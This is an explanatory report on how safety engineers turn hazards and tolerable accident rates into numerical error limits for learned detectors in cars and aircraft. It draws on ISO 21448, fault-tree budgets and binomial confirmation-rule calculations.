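# Deriving performance requirements for learned components from system hazards

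## Hazards, safety targets and the errors a detector makes

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. In cars and aircraft it is usually an object detector, a program that takes a camera image or a laser scan and lists the objects in it and their positions. Safety engineers and machine-learning developers have to agree on how good such a component must be, but they start from different places. Safety engineers start from hazards, which are states or behaviours of the whole system that can lead to harm, and from an acceptance criterion, which is the rate or level of harm that someone has judged tolerable. Developers start from scores on test images. A performance requirement has to connect the hazards and the acceptance criterion to those scores by steps that someone outside both groups can check.

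*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes one of the smallest systems in which the problem appears, a trained pedestrian detector that feeds a braking controller with fixed logic. The controller always responds the same way to the same report, but the detector's output varies with clothing, body size, light and weather. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), perception systems built with machine learning "will never be perfect". A developer therefore can't meet a requirement never to miss a pedestrian, and the requirement needs to include a number.

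### From the hazard to the trained model

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) documents the whole path from hazards to performance requirements for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that stops a car from hitting pedestrians. SMIRK exists only in a simulator. Its developers published the complete safety case, which is the structured argument and evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Deriving requirements starts with hazard analysis, in which engineers list the system's functions and ask how each could go wrong. The Volpe National Transportation Systems Center, which studied lane-centring, steering and braking systems with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, used seven guide words for this, including "loss of function" and "not requested". For automatic braking, "loss of function" means the car fails to brake and hits a pedestrian, and "not requested" means it brakes hard for no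 reason. SMIRK's developers identified the same two hazards in a workshop and called them "missed pedestrian" and "ghost braking".

Engineers then rate each hazard on three scales.

- Severity is the extent of harm to people if the crash happens, from no injuries (S0) to life-threatening or fatal ones (S3).
- Exposure is the probability of being in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, from "incredible" (E0) to high (E4).
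- Controllability is the ability of the people involved to avoid the harm by reacting in time, from generally controllable (C0) to difficult or impossible to control (C3).

A table in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for failures of electronics, converts a hazard's ratings for severity, exposure and controllability into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A up to D, or into "QM" where ordinary quality management is enough. When severity and exposure both have the highest rating, a hazard that drivers can easily control gets level B and an uncontrollable one gets level D.

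SMIRK's developers rated a missed pedestrian very severe but highly controllable, because a driver is present and can brake. They rated ghost braking slightly less severe but almost uncontrollable, because the driver has no chance to counteract it. Without a driver, a missed pedestrian is no longer highly controllable. Volpe assigned C3 to vehicles at the two highest levels of automation, some of which have no steering wheel or pedals. A detector with the same error rate can therefore face a stricter requirement in a car without a driver.

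The limit on how many pedestrians a car may miss has to come from an acceptance criterion, because an ASIL only sets how rigorously engineers must develop and test a function. That criterion might be based on the record of an existing system or on the performance of a careful and competent human driver.

All of these ratings presuppose an operational design domain, which is the stated set of roads, weather and speeds for which the makers designed the system. SMIRK's domain is deliberately small, covering only single-lane asphalt roads in open country, in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that safety guarantees cannot be assumed to hold once a system leaves its domain. The National Academies point out that a car cannot always detect that it has left,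 because the check for fog or darkness may itself depend on an error-prone learned component.

The next step is to set a requirement on the vehicle. SMIRK's is, in substance, to start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" covers missed pedestrians and the "only if" covers ghost braking.

Regulators also write requirements at this level. The US regulation *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR) requires cars travelling between 10 and 73 km/h to brake automatically for pedestrians. On the test track, the car must not hit a mannequin that crosses the road, stands in it or walks along it, in daylight and, in some tests, in the dark. It must also not brake sharply for a steel plate on the road or a gap between two parked cars. The compliance date is 1 September 2029, but NHTSA proposed in November 2026 to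 move it to 2031, according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). The rule sets no error rate for the detector, so a carmaker whose car passes this limited set of runs still has to decide how often the detector may fail.

The requirement on the component depends on the vehicle's internal design. In SMIRK, a radar tracks objects ahead and calculates the time to collision. The system passes a camera image to the learned detector only when that time falls below four seconds. The developers therefore required the pedestrian recognition component to identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the time to collision is below four seconds, and to reject inputs that do not resemble the training data. If the radar misses a pedestrian, the detector does not receive the image, so improving the detector would not help.

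Last come targets that developers can test on images. For objects less than four seconds away, SMIRK's component must reach:

- 93% accuracy for pedestrians within 80 metres
- at most 7% missed pedestrians within 50 metres
- false positives in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres
- in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, no pedestrian missed in more than one image
- positions correct to within 50 centimetres
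- a speed of at least ten images per second

The 80-metre distance fits the domain because a car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds. These targets apply to the whole recognition component, which contains a trained detector and a set of checks that can reject its detections. If the checks reject some correct detections, the detector alone has to do better than the component's target.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes who should set the requirements at each stage. Domain experts or regulations supply the system's safety requirements, including the tolerable risk. Safety engineers work out how the component could contribute to each hazard and allocate safety requirements to it. These requirements don't yet refer to any machine-learning metric. Developers and safety engineers then work together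 to translate them into requirements on the model.

### What counts as an error

A false negative, or miss, is a real object that the detector does not report. A false positive is a report of an object that is not there. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. Suppose two detectors each process 1,000 images. Every image contains one pedestrian, who is within 50 metres in 400 of the images and farther away in the other 600.

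| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians reported | 930 | 930 |
| Missed beyond 50 m | 68 | 10 |
| Missed within 50 m | 2 | 60 |
| False positives | 40 | 40 |
| Recall | 93% | 93% |
| Precision | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| Miss rate within 50 m | 0.5% | 15% |

Detectors A and B get identical results on the usual scores, which count every miss equally, wherever the pedestrian stands. Detector A mostly misses people whom the car still has time to detect in a later image, while Detector B misses people the car is about to hit and would fail SMIRK's 7% limit by a wide margin.

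Unlike most tables of this sort, this one omits true negatives, the cases where nothing was there and the program correctly reported nothing. They cannot be counted because an image has no definite number of places without a pedestrian. A false positive rate needs the number of true negatives in its denominator, so SMIRK's developers limited false positives per image instead.

Classification errors also differ in their consequences. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car that misreads a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less dangerous than one that misreads it as 70 mph. Training makes matters worse because learning algorithms ordinarily minimise the average error over the whole data set, which is easiest to do by performing well on common cases. The National Academies conclude that error rates should be much smaller in scenarios that lead to severe harm, but a low average error does not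 guarantee this.

More elaborate scores have the same weakness. Mean average precision, a standard score for object detectors, combines recall, precision and the overlap between the reported box and the true one. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, set a minimum of 0.90 for it in an example about stop signs. But their safety requirement on position is in metres on the road, while the score measures overlap in the image. They acknowledge that the developer must calculate distances from the video and show that a detector that reaches the minimum score also meets the safety requirement.

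### Frames, encounters and hours

A frame is one image or one laser scan. Harm depends on encounters, each of which is one approach to one pedestrian and contains many frames. A car travelling at 70 km/h and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 27 metres to stop, ignoring any delay in the brakes. If the detector starts working 78 metres from the pedestrian, it has 51 metres, or about 2.6 seconds, to produce a usable report. At ten frames per second, that is about 26 frames.

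A tracker and a confirmation rule usually process the detections before the vehicle brakes. The tracker links detections over time and retains an object through short gaps. The confirmation rule accepts an object only after a set number of detections in a set number of frames, such as three in five. This suppresses false detections that appear in a single frame, but it also delays the response to real objects. At 70 km/h, the vehicle travels almost two metres during each additional frame of waiting.

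Because of this software, a per-frame figure alone is a poor guide to how often the car will fail to react to a pedestrian. Suppose a detector misses the pedestrian in 7% of frames over 100 approaches with 25 usable frames each, for a total of 175 misses. If the misses are scattered, an average of fewer than two per approach, the tracker bridges them and the car stops every time. If they all fall on the same seven pedestrians, the car never reacts to those seven. The per-frame miss rate is 7% in both cases, but the share of failed encounters is zero in the first and 7% in the second. Real detectors fall between these extremes because neighbouring frames look alike and tend to fail together.

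An acceptance criterion typically uses yet another unit, hours or miles of driving. The link to encounters is a multiplication:

failures per hour = encounters per hour × probability of failure per encounter

Paterson and colleagues apply this reasoning to stop signs. They start from a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles and use the number of signs a vehicle meets over that distance to calculate the allowed probability of missing any single sign. They do not specify the figures, but if, for example, one missed sign per 100,000 miles is tolerable and the car passes 500 signs every 1,000 miles, it may miss one sign in 50,000. At an average of 30 miles per hour, the same tolerance is one missed sign in about 3,300 hours.

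Deriving a per-frame requirement from this also takes the frame rate, the number of detections the decision software needs, and the distance at which the car must begin to slow. Paterson and colleagues name these factors and then state their result, a correct detection in 95% of frames in which a stop sign is within 80 metres. They don't show the calculation, so a reader cannot tell whether 90% would have been enough or whether 99% was necessary.

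False positives need the same conversion. The stop-sign example allows a false detection in just under 1% of frames. At ten frames per second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so the limit allows almost 360 false detections an hour. The number of needless stops depends on the confirmation rule and on what causes the errors. A stray reflection may last one frame, but an advertising board that resembles a stop sign can cause a false detection in every frame until the car has passed it, and a three-in-five rule won't filter that out.

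### What a requirement has to state

Czarnecki and Salay (2019) argue in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* that a perception specification should list what the system must perceive and set a detection range and limits on uncertainty and timing, with values that depend on the driving scenario. In the pedestrian case, a requirement needs six things to be both traceable to a hazard and testable.

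The first item, the object, needs a careful definition. Czarnecki and Salay define a pedestrian as a person in the road who is neither riding nor inside a vehicle, which excludes cyclists. SMIRK's definition also requires the person to be upright, so its requirements don't cover someone lying on the road. The region is the area in which a miss matters, such as on or close to the road and within 50 metres. The condition covers light, weather, partial concealment and anything else that changes how often the detector errs. The time window sets how soon, or in how many frames out of how many, the report must arrive. The error rate needs a unit, such as per frame, per encounter or per hour. The last item, statistical confidence, is how sure we must be from the test that the true rate is below the limit. A test with no misses in 50 encounters and one with no misses in 50,000 both measure a rate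 of zero, but the second is much stronger evidence that the true rate is low. Statistical confidence is unrelated to the confidence score that a detector attaches to each report. None of SMIRK's six performance targets states a statistical confidence level.

AMLAS, the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, asks developers to trace a model's requirements back to the system's hazards. The requirements must relate to the outputs that the system's safety assessment has identified as safety-related, and cannot be "just generic performance measures". Developers must also document why the model's requirements preserve the intent of the component's requirements, and support this with expert review or by simulating a system that meets the model's.

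AMLAS gives no method for calculating the number. It takes the tolerable risk as an input and explicitly assumes that the requirements allocated to the component are correct. In its pedestrian example, the component must identify people at a crossing 50 metres ahead and the model must have an accuracy of at least 0.93, but no calculation connects the two requirements. A team can therefore follow the guidance and trace the requirements all the way from hazard to model without deriving the final figure. Aviation has a similar gap. According to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), several aviation guidelines contain no example of turning a quantitative safety objective into a performance requirement for a single item, and they do not apply to items that include machine learning.

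## Dividing a tolerable accident rate among the parts of a system

An ASIL does not specify a rate, so engineers need to choose a numerical acceptance criterion, such as one injury in ten million hours of driving, and a way to divide that number among the system's parts. Together, these choices can change a detector's target by a factor of thousands.

### Where the top number comes from

Carmakers rely mainly on ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without any electronic fault because a sensor or an algorithm is not good enough for the situation. It lists four principles for accepting a risk.

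- GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"): the new system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones.
- Positive risk balance: the system must prevent more harm than it causes.
- Minimum endogenous mortality: the system must not noticeably raise the risk of death for the age group whose natural death rate is lowest.
- ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"): developers must keep reducing the risk until the cost and effort of going further become unreasonable.

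Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that all four need a benchmark. In the standard's own example, the benchmark for an automatic emergency brake comes from crash statistics. The hazard is ghost braking, where the car brakes for no reason and a following car can run into it. Ghost braking must happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. To find the average distance between such collisions, engineers divide the distance that all vehicles cover in a year by the number of collisions. With invented round figures, 600 billion kilometres and 300,000 collisions give one collision every 2 million kilometres, so the car may ghost brake at most once in that distance.

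Even this simple division involves judgement. The standard suggests using the highest estimate of distance and the lowest estimate of collisions, and allows an extra safety factor. Treating every ghost braking as a crash makes the limit stricter than it needs to be. But the full human crash rate is a lenient benchmark, because an emergency brake has to prevent more crashes than it causes and cannot prevent every rear-end collision.

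People also disagree about how much safer than a human a machine should be. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, cite studies of self-driving cars whose targets range from parity with human drivers to a hundred times safer. Changing this target changes every component target derived from it by the same factor. For other machines, a human record may not exist. Dong and colleagues suggest human divers as the benchmark for an underwater inspection robot, but warn that statistics on divers' performance may be lacking. More recently, Fraunhofer's *What is an acceptable risk?* (2025) proposes aiming for "effectively no fleet incidents". Taken literally, this would make the tolerable rate per car depend on how many cars the maker sells.

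Regulation does not set the number either. The UN's rules on automated lane keeping require assessors to be competent in ISO 21448, and Germany accepts compliance with that standard as a state-of-the-art safety assessment. But Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) found in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that the standard's binding clauses on risk evaluation and validation don't require anyone to quantify a risk.

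Aircraft makers have less freedom. Their safety engineers sort the effects of each failure into five severity categories, and official guidance limits how often a failure may occur based on its category. A catastrophic failure must occur less than once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour), as Putze and colleagues note. According to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, guidance for small aeroplanes allows a minor failure, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, once in a thousand hours (10⁻³ per hour). Engineers still choose the category, and that choice can change the limit by a factor of up to a million.

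### From a rate of harm to a rate of misbehaviour

A limit on injuries is not yet a limit on what the car does, since most ghost braking injures nobody. An annex to ISO 21448 makes the conversion with conditional probabilities, in a formula that both Putze and colleagues and Betschinske and colleagues reproduce:

R_HB = A_H ÷ (P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C))

Here A_H is the tolerable rate of harm and R_HB is the tolerable rate of the hazardous behaviour. P(E|HB) is the probability that the behaviour happens in circumstances where it can do harm. P(C|E) is the probability that nobody then controls the situation, and P(S|C) is the probability that the outcome is as severe as the acceptance criterion specifies.

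Suppose one injury from ghost braking per ten million hours is tolerable. When the car brakes without cause, another car is following closely one time in ten, its driver fails to react in time in a tenth of those cases, and a tenth of the resulting collisions injure someone. The car may then brake without cause once in 10,000 hours, a thousand times the tolerable injury rate. If each of the three probabilities is really one in five, the limit becomes once in 80,000 hours.

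Putze and colleagues argue that each probability in the formula should depend on everything that came before it, so the severity term should refer to collisions that follow ghost braking, not to uncontrolled situations in general. They also object that the formula treats one hazardous behaviour as the only cause of the harm. In their example, ice falling from a lorry injures people in the car behind, either because that car kept too short a distance or because it swerved badly. If each behaviour caused injuries at the full tolerable rate, the total would be twice that rate. They therefore add up the contributions of all known combinations of trigger, behaviour and event.

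Their remaining objection, and the hardest to fix, is that the standard's example takes the three probabilities as known from field data, when they depend on the system itself. A car that prefers motorways or drives only in traffic jams has a lorry in front of it more often. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) give a braking example in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*. If a fault limits a human-driven car to braking at 4 metres per second squared, engineers can estimate from driving records how often a driver needs to brake harder than that. An automated car that detects the fault can slow down early and leave larger gaps, so it will seldom need to brake harder. Human exposure figures would be wrong for such a car, and using its own figures is circular until the design is finished.

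For missed objects, engineers express exposure as the rate of encounters and multiply it by the probability of failure in each encounter. Betschinske and colleagues describe this second decomposition, which also comes from an annex to ISO 21448. Engineers can estimate the two factors separately, for example by counting pedestrians in ordinary traffic and measuring misses in a dedicated test.

### A budget for each kind of accident

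Warg and colleagues start from consequences rather than a list of hazards and driving situations, because an automated car can meet a virtually unlimited number of situations. A quantitative risk norm divides outcomes into classes, from frightening another road user to killing someone, and sets a maximum frequency for each class. Engineers then sort every conceivable incident into types, such as pedestrian collisions below 10 km/h and those above it. Each type gets its own maximum frequency, which becomes a safety goal for the car. In every consequence class, the contributions of all incident types must add up to less than that class's limit.

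Suppose the limit for severe injuries is 10⁻⁷ per hour, and half of the fast pedestrian collisions and 2% of the slow ones injure someone severely. If engineers allow fast collisions at 10⁻⁷ per hour and slow ones at 10⁻⁶, the fast collisions use up 5 × 10⁻⁸ of the limit and the slow ones 2 × 10⁻⁸, which leaves 3 × 10⁻⁸ for all other types combined. Many other pairs of collision limits would also satisfy the norm.

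This scheme addresses the sum missing from the ISO formula, which Putze and colleagues later criticised. It also makes the list of safety goals complete by construction, because every incident belongs to some type. It doesn't supply the limits, and Warg and colleagues consider "safe enough" an open question, bounded by what society and customers will accept and by the state of the art. *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) continues in this direction by turning quantitative risk criteria into constraints on the car's driving decisions.

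### Splitting the rate with a fault tree

Engineers commonly draw a fault tree to divide the rate of a hazardous behaviour among components. The unwanted event is at the top, and the tree branches down to the component failures that can cause it. An OR gate joins branches when any one failure is enough, and their probabilities add up as long as they are small. An AND gate joins branches when several failures have to coincide, and their probabilities multiply if the failures are independent. Engineers can work up the tree to predict how often the top event will happen, or down it to give each component a risk budget.

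In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Ganesh Pai divides a tolerable failure rate among the parts of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. A trained network detects the signs in camera images. Pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so a faulty warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault in the warning display, the controller, other hardware or the sign detection is enough to cause one. Pai allows the sign detection 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight, or 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, because an aircraft meets two signs per flight on average.

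Over the four-hour flight that Pai assumes, the top limit is 4 × 10⁻³, so the detector's share before the halving was a tenth of that. Pai took this budget from an earlier assessment by Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), "for convenience" and comparison, and notes that other budgets would change the requirements. But he corrected their tree, which had treated a missing warning as the warning function being unavailable. A working system can also fail to warn, and detectors mostly fail in this way.

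### One accident rate, six targets

Suppose, for illustration, that one collision with a pedestrian per million hours is tolerable, and that the car meets someone it would hit without braking once every ten hours. The car may then hit the pedestrian in at most one of every 100,000 such encounters. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) derives its allowed probability of impact from the same ratio, the time between encounters with pedestrians divided by the tolerable time between accidents.

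Five parts can each cause the failure alone: the detector, the tracker, the braking controller, the brakes and the power supply. The table gives the share of encounters in which one detector is allowed to miss the pedestrian under different designs.

| Design and split | Allowed misses per detector | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for all five parts | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 500,000 |
| 90% of the budget for detection | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 110,000 |
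| 90%, two detectors that fail independently | 3 × 10⁻³ | 330 |
| 90%, two detectors, the second also misses a tenth of what the first misses | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 11,000 |
| 90%, one detector, driver rescues 99% of failures | 9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,100 |
| 90%, two independent detectors, driver rescues 99% | 3 × 10⁻² | 33 |

In the designs with two detectors, either one can trigger the brakes, so the car fails only if both miss. The most lenient target is 15,000 times as high as the strictest, even though the tolerable accident rate is the same for both.

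Giving the detector a generous share of the tolerable accident rate, instead of an equal one, relaxes its target by less than a factor of five. This is still sensible because engineers can usually make a power supply more reliable at less cost than a detector. Redundancy and the driver make a far larger difference, but their effects depend on assumptions that are hard to check.

Two detectors that can each trigger the brakes also produce more ghost braking, since a false positive from either is enough. Three sensors with a majority vote avoid this. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework behind BMW's first car that lets the driver look away from the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In a simplified example, a camera, a laser scanner and a radar each look for pedestrians, and the car brakes when at least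 two report one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. After an allowance for the small counts, their estimated miss probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If their failures are independent, the vote misses a pedestrian with probability 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Engineers would need about 100,000 encounters to support the same figure by testing the system only as a whole.

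Nearly all of that reduction comes from assuming independence. Suppose a shared cause, such as a pedestrian being half hidden behind a van, makes all three sensors fail in one encounter in 10,000. The system then fails about ten times as often as the calculation predicts, and a test of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of containing no such case. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis, and their framework includes a separate step for dependent failures. Betschinske and colleagues describe a statistical model for sensors that tend to fail together, but users still have to estimate how strongly the failures are linked.

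Credit for a driver raises a similar problem, though it works well for some assistance systems. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system with a simple limit on steering force that prevents sudden swerves. The driver can correct a gentle drift, so the carmaker might accept one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours and demonstrate that rate on the road. Once the driver may look away, the carmaker can claim little of this credit.

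Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, conclude that expecting a driver to supervise automated lane keeping is neither reasonable nor ethical, because drivers may not notice that a network is failing and a software update can change the car's behaviour overnight. A related objection applies to Pai's aircraft example. The missing warning counts as minor because the pilots are looking out for signs, but the warning is meant for distracted crews who have already failed to look.

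### Whether a learned component has a failure probability

This arithmetic assumes that a learned component has a failure probability, but aviation engineers do not assign one to software. Hardware breaks at random, whereas a program with an error gives the same wrong answer to the same input every time. Aviation guidelines therefore assign each piece of software a development assurance level, which sets how rigorously developers must look for and correct errors. The guidelines omit software failure probabilities by design, and the recommended practice for fault trees leaves out software errors.

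Pai accepts that a trained network is just as deterministic once its developers have fixed it. The randomness comes from the inputs. If each possible input x occurs with a probability Pr(x), then

probability of failure = sum of Pr(x) over all inputs x that the network gets wrong

This is the long-run share of wrong answers. Dong and colleagues define "probability of misclassification per random input" the same way, and adapted it from an established reliability measure for conventional software.

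The definition is sound, but it applies to any deterministic program, including the software that aviation guidelines keep out of fault trees. A better reason for treating learned components differently is practical. Developers of conventional software can compare a program with its specification and correct every error they find, so it makes some sense to aim for zero errors. ISO 26262 relies on the same idea. Werling and colleagues argue that this idea does not suit perception, because intensive testing will always turn up cases in which the system breaks its requirement. A fault tree that leaves out the detector's errors may therefore omit its largest branch.

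Pai's reply also depends on the distribution of inputs staying the same. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians in daylight and 5% at dusk. If 1% of encounters happen at dusk, it misses about 0.15% overall. If 20% do, the same detector misses about 1.1%, seven times as many. Pai acknowledges this and asks for a careful description of the operational design domain and of the period over which the inputs will remain stable.

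Even a stable distribution is hard to learn. Dong and colleagues tested their method on an artificial problem in which a classifier labels points in a square. The classifier got 1.8% of the test points wrong. They then simulated many points in each small region, weighted the regions by how often inputs fall there, and estimated a failure probability of 0.49%. The two figures differ by a factor of almost four on a problem with only two input values. Each camera image in their underwater study contains almost 200,000. Dong and colleagues list learning the distribution from sparse data among the inherent difficulties of assessing learned components.

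The probabilities multiplied at an AND gate in a fault tree must also refer to the same conditions. Suppose a detector and a driver each miss one pedestrian in ten in fog and none in clear weather, and a tenth of all encounters happen in fog. Each misses 1% overall, and multiplying these rates gives a probability of one in 10,000 that both will miss the same pedestrian. The actual probability is one in 1,000, even if their failures within fog are independent.

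A fault tree can therefore include a learned component if the component's failure probability is given for a stated distribution of inputs, with separate values for conditions that also affect other branches. Pai uses his tree only to set requirements, including a per-image limit calculated from the budget. Tests on realistic data must then show that the component meets them. He expects regulators to make such links between safety objectives and learned components mandatory. A 2024 concept paper by EASA, the European aviation regulator, already proposes them.

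### Who chooses the split

Integrity levels are a poor guide to how accurate a detector has to be. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) analyse a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception software wrongly judges a road suitable, drivers may let go when they still need to steer. Because the driver remains responsible for the car, the function receives only a QM rating, not an ASIL. Yet the analysts rated the possible injuries as severe and the situation as not easily controllable. ISO 21448 requires an acceptance criterion for any hazard that is neither harmless nor generally controllable, so a component without an ASIL may still need a strict limit on its errors.

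ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's newer guidance on artificial intelligence, covers the development and testing of learned components. According to Werling and colleagues, it assumes that developers have already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to break the vehicle's risk criterion down into error rates and assign them to the component. They found that, for cars that drive without constant supervision, ISO 21448 suggests such a breakdown but "stays vague" about how to do it. Following the references between these documents does not lead a developer to a way of calculating the error rates.

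Dong and colleagues propose a procedure to fill this gap. Analysts first apply guide words to the data passing between components, much as Volpe did for whole vehicle functions. In the underwater robot, a "wrong value" from the object detector can lead to erratic navigation or a collision with the equipment the robot is inspecting. The analysts link each cause to its consequences in a chain of events and combine the chains into fault trees. They then try different failure probabilities for the components until they find a set that is practical to achieve and keeps the probability of the top event tolerable. The published tree for the robot shows how misclassification can lead to an accident, but it contains no numerical targets for how much misclassification is acceptable.

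Searching for a practical set is reasonable engineering, but the result depends partly on what today's components can do, so a team with a better radar would arrive at a different target for the camera. *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) replaces some of this discretion with a rule from game theory, the Shapley value. Each member of a group is credited with the average of what it adds, taken over every order in which the members could join. Two teams that agree on how well each combination of components performs will get the same split. They still have to measure those combinations, and a developer may not be able to achieve a component's fair share of the risk.

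In their safety argument, Klaes, Adler and colleagues claim both that the component meets its allocated probabilistic target with a stated level of confidence and that developers have reduced the risk from its failures as far as is reasonably practicable. They propose tracking the costs and benefits of quality work and defining in advance when developers may stop, because evidence-based targets for individual safety measures are lacking.

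## Calculating the allowed miss rate per image from a sequence of images

Once a detector has a failure budget, its developers still need a limit on the probability that it misses a sign in a single image. Ganesh Pai's *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* derives this limit for the system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. The budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ failures per sign leads to a per-image miss probability of at most 0.1. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) had earlier arrived at 0.19 for the same system.

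A camera on the aircraft films the scene ahead, and the network processes one image at a time. Pai counts a result as a hit only if the network puts a correct box around the sign and labels it correctly. Everything else is a miss. A confirmation rule then accepts the sign if at least six of 12 consecutive results are hits, in any order. If seven or more are misses, the crew gets no alert.

### The binomial model

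Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in any one image, and suppose that the 12 results are independent, meaning that a miss in one image tells us nothing about the others. One particular sequence of seven misses and five hits then has probability p⁷(1 − p)⁵. There are 792 ways to place seven misses among 12 images, so the probability of exactly seven misses is 792 p⁷(1 − p)⁵. Adding the corresponding terms for eight to 12 misses gives a binomial formula:

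P(no confirmation) = sum of C(12, m) × pᵐ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵐ, for m = 7 to 12

Here C(12, m) is the number of ways to place m misses among 12 images. For p = 0.1, the probability of exactly seven misses is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, and eight or more misses add 0.3 × 10⁻⁵. The total of 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ is a quarter of the budget. The total reaches the full budget at p ≈ 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. The network therefore needs a recall of at least 90% in testing.

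That recall is modest for a safety function, but it suffices because the confirmation rule reduces a miss rate of one in ten images to one in 20,000 signs.

The budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ applies to each sign and assumes a four-hour flight with two signs. Pai calls it a limit per flight or per taxi operation, although he has already divided by the number of signs. If it were a limit per flight, each sign would be allowed only 10⁻⁴, and the highest acceptable p would fall from 0.124 to 0.111, which is still above the target of 0.1.

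Flight length has a larger effect. An aircraft that flies for one hour at a time still passes two signs per flight, but its failures are spread over a quarter of the flying time. Its budget is therefore 5 × 10⁻⁵ per sign, and the same network on the same taxiways, with p = 0.1, uses all of it.

### Choosing the confirmation rule

The budget does not determine the threshold of six detections out of 12. Pai considers five, six and seven and picks six. Requiring fewer detections lets the network miss the sign in more images, but it also makes the rule easier to satisfy when there is no sign. For the last column of this table, we assume that the network falsely reports a sign in 5% of images without one, again independently.

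| Detections needed out of 12 | Highest acceptable miss probability per image | False confirmations in 12 images without a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23.0% | 1 in 450 |
| 5 | 17.3% | 1 in 5,400 |
| 6 | 12.4% | 1 in 90,000 |
| 7 | 8.3% | 1 in 2 million |

Twelve images take about 1.2 seconds, so ten minutes of taxiing contain 500 non-overlapping windows of that length. If an alert requires six detections in a window, the crew would get a false alert in about one taxi operation in 180. Requiring five would raise that to one in 11, and requiring four would produce about one false alert in every operation. Pilots who hear a false alert on every taxi will soon stop responding to real ones.

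Pai's calculation leaves out false confirmations. He assumes that the scene contains nothing that resembles a no-entry sign, and he analyses only approaches to real signs. Yet in his fault tree, missed signs and false confirmations are two forms of the same malfunction and share one budget, all of which he gives to missed signs. Reserving half for false confirmations would lower the limit on p to 0.111 and rule out confirmation rules that are too loose. He acknowledges that the requirements are "more optimistic than they should be" without false positives, which he plans to add using a multinomial model that handles more than two kinds of result per image.

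The choice of rule also explains most of the difference from the earlier study. Dmitriev and colleagues required five detections and calculated their limit of 0.19 with a Poisson distribution, which describes rare events whose count has no upper limit. Misses in 12 images cannot exceed 12 and, at these rates, are not rare. According to Pai, the earlier study acknowledged that a binomial distribution is more precise but gave little justification for its choices. The binomial formula gives a limit of 0.173 for five detections, so the looser rule accounts for the increase from 0.124 to 0.173, and the Poisson distribution accounts for the increase from 0.173 to 0.19.

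At a miss probability of 0.19 with five detections, the binomial formula gives 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ failures per sign, twice the budget per sign. This equals the budget per flight before it is divided by two signs, which may be a coincidence.

### Where the 12 images come from

Pai takes the number of images from the earlier study and lists its inputs without repeating the calculation, but simple mechanics reproduces it. The system must detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.43 metres per second, and a pilot who takes three seconds to react to the alert uses up 46.3 metres. Braking at 6 metres per second squared then takes 15.43² ÷ (2 × 6) = 19.8 metres. The time left for detection is

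(85 − 46.3 − 19.8) ÷ 15.43 ≈ 1.2 seconds

At ten images per second, that is 12 images.

The distance available for detection is what remains after subtracting the distance needed for the pilot and the brakes. It is a small difference between large numbers, so modest changes in the inputs have a large effect on it. The next table uses the same budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign and assumes that detections are required in half the images, rounded up.

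| Case | Time left | Images | Detections needed | Highest acceptable miss probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published values | 1.2 s | 12 | 6 | 12.4% |
| Pilot reacts in 3.5 s | 0.7 s | 7 | 4 | 5.0% |
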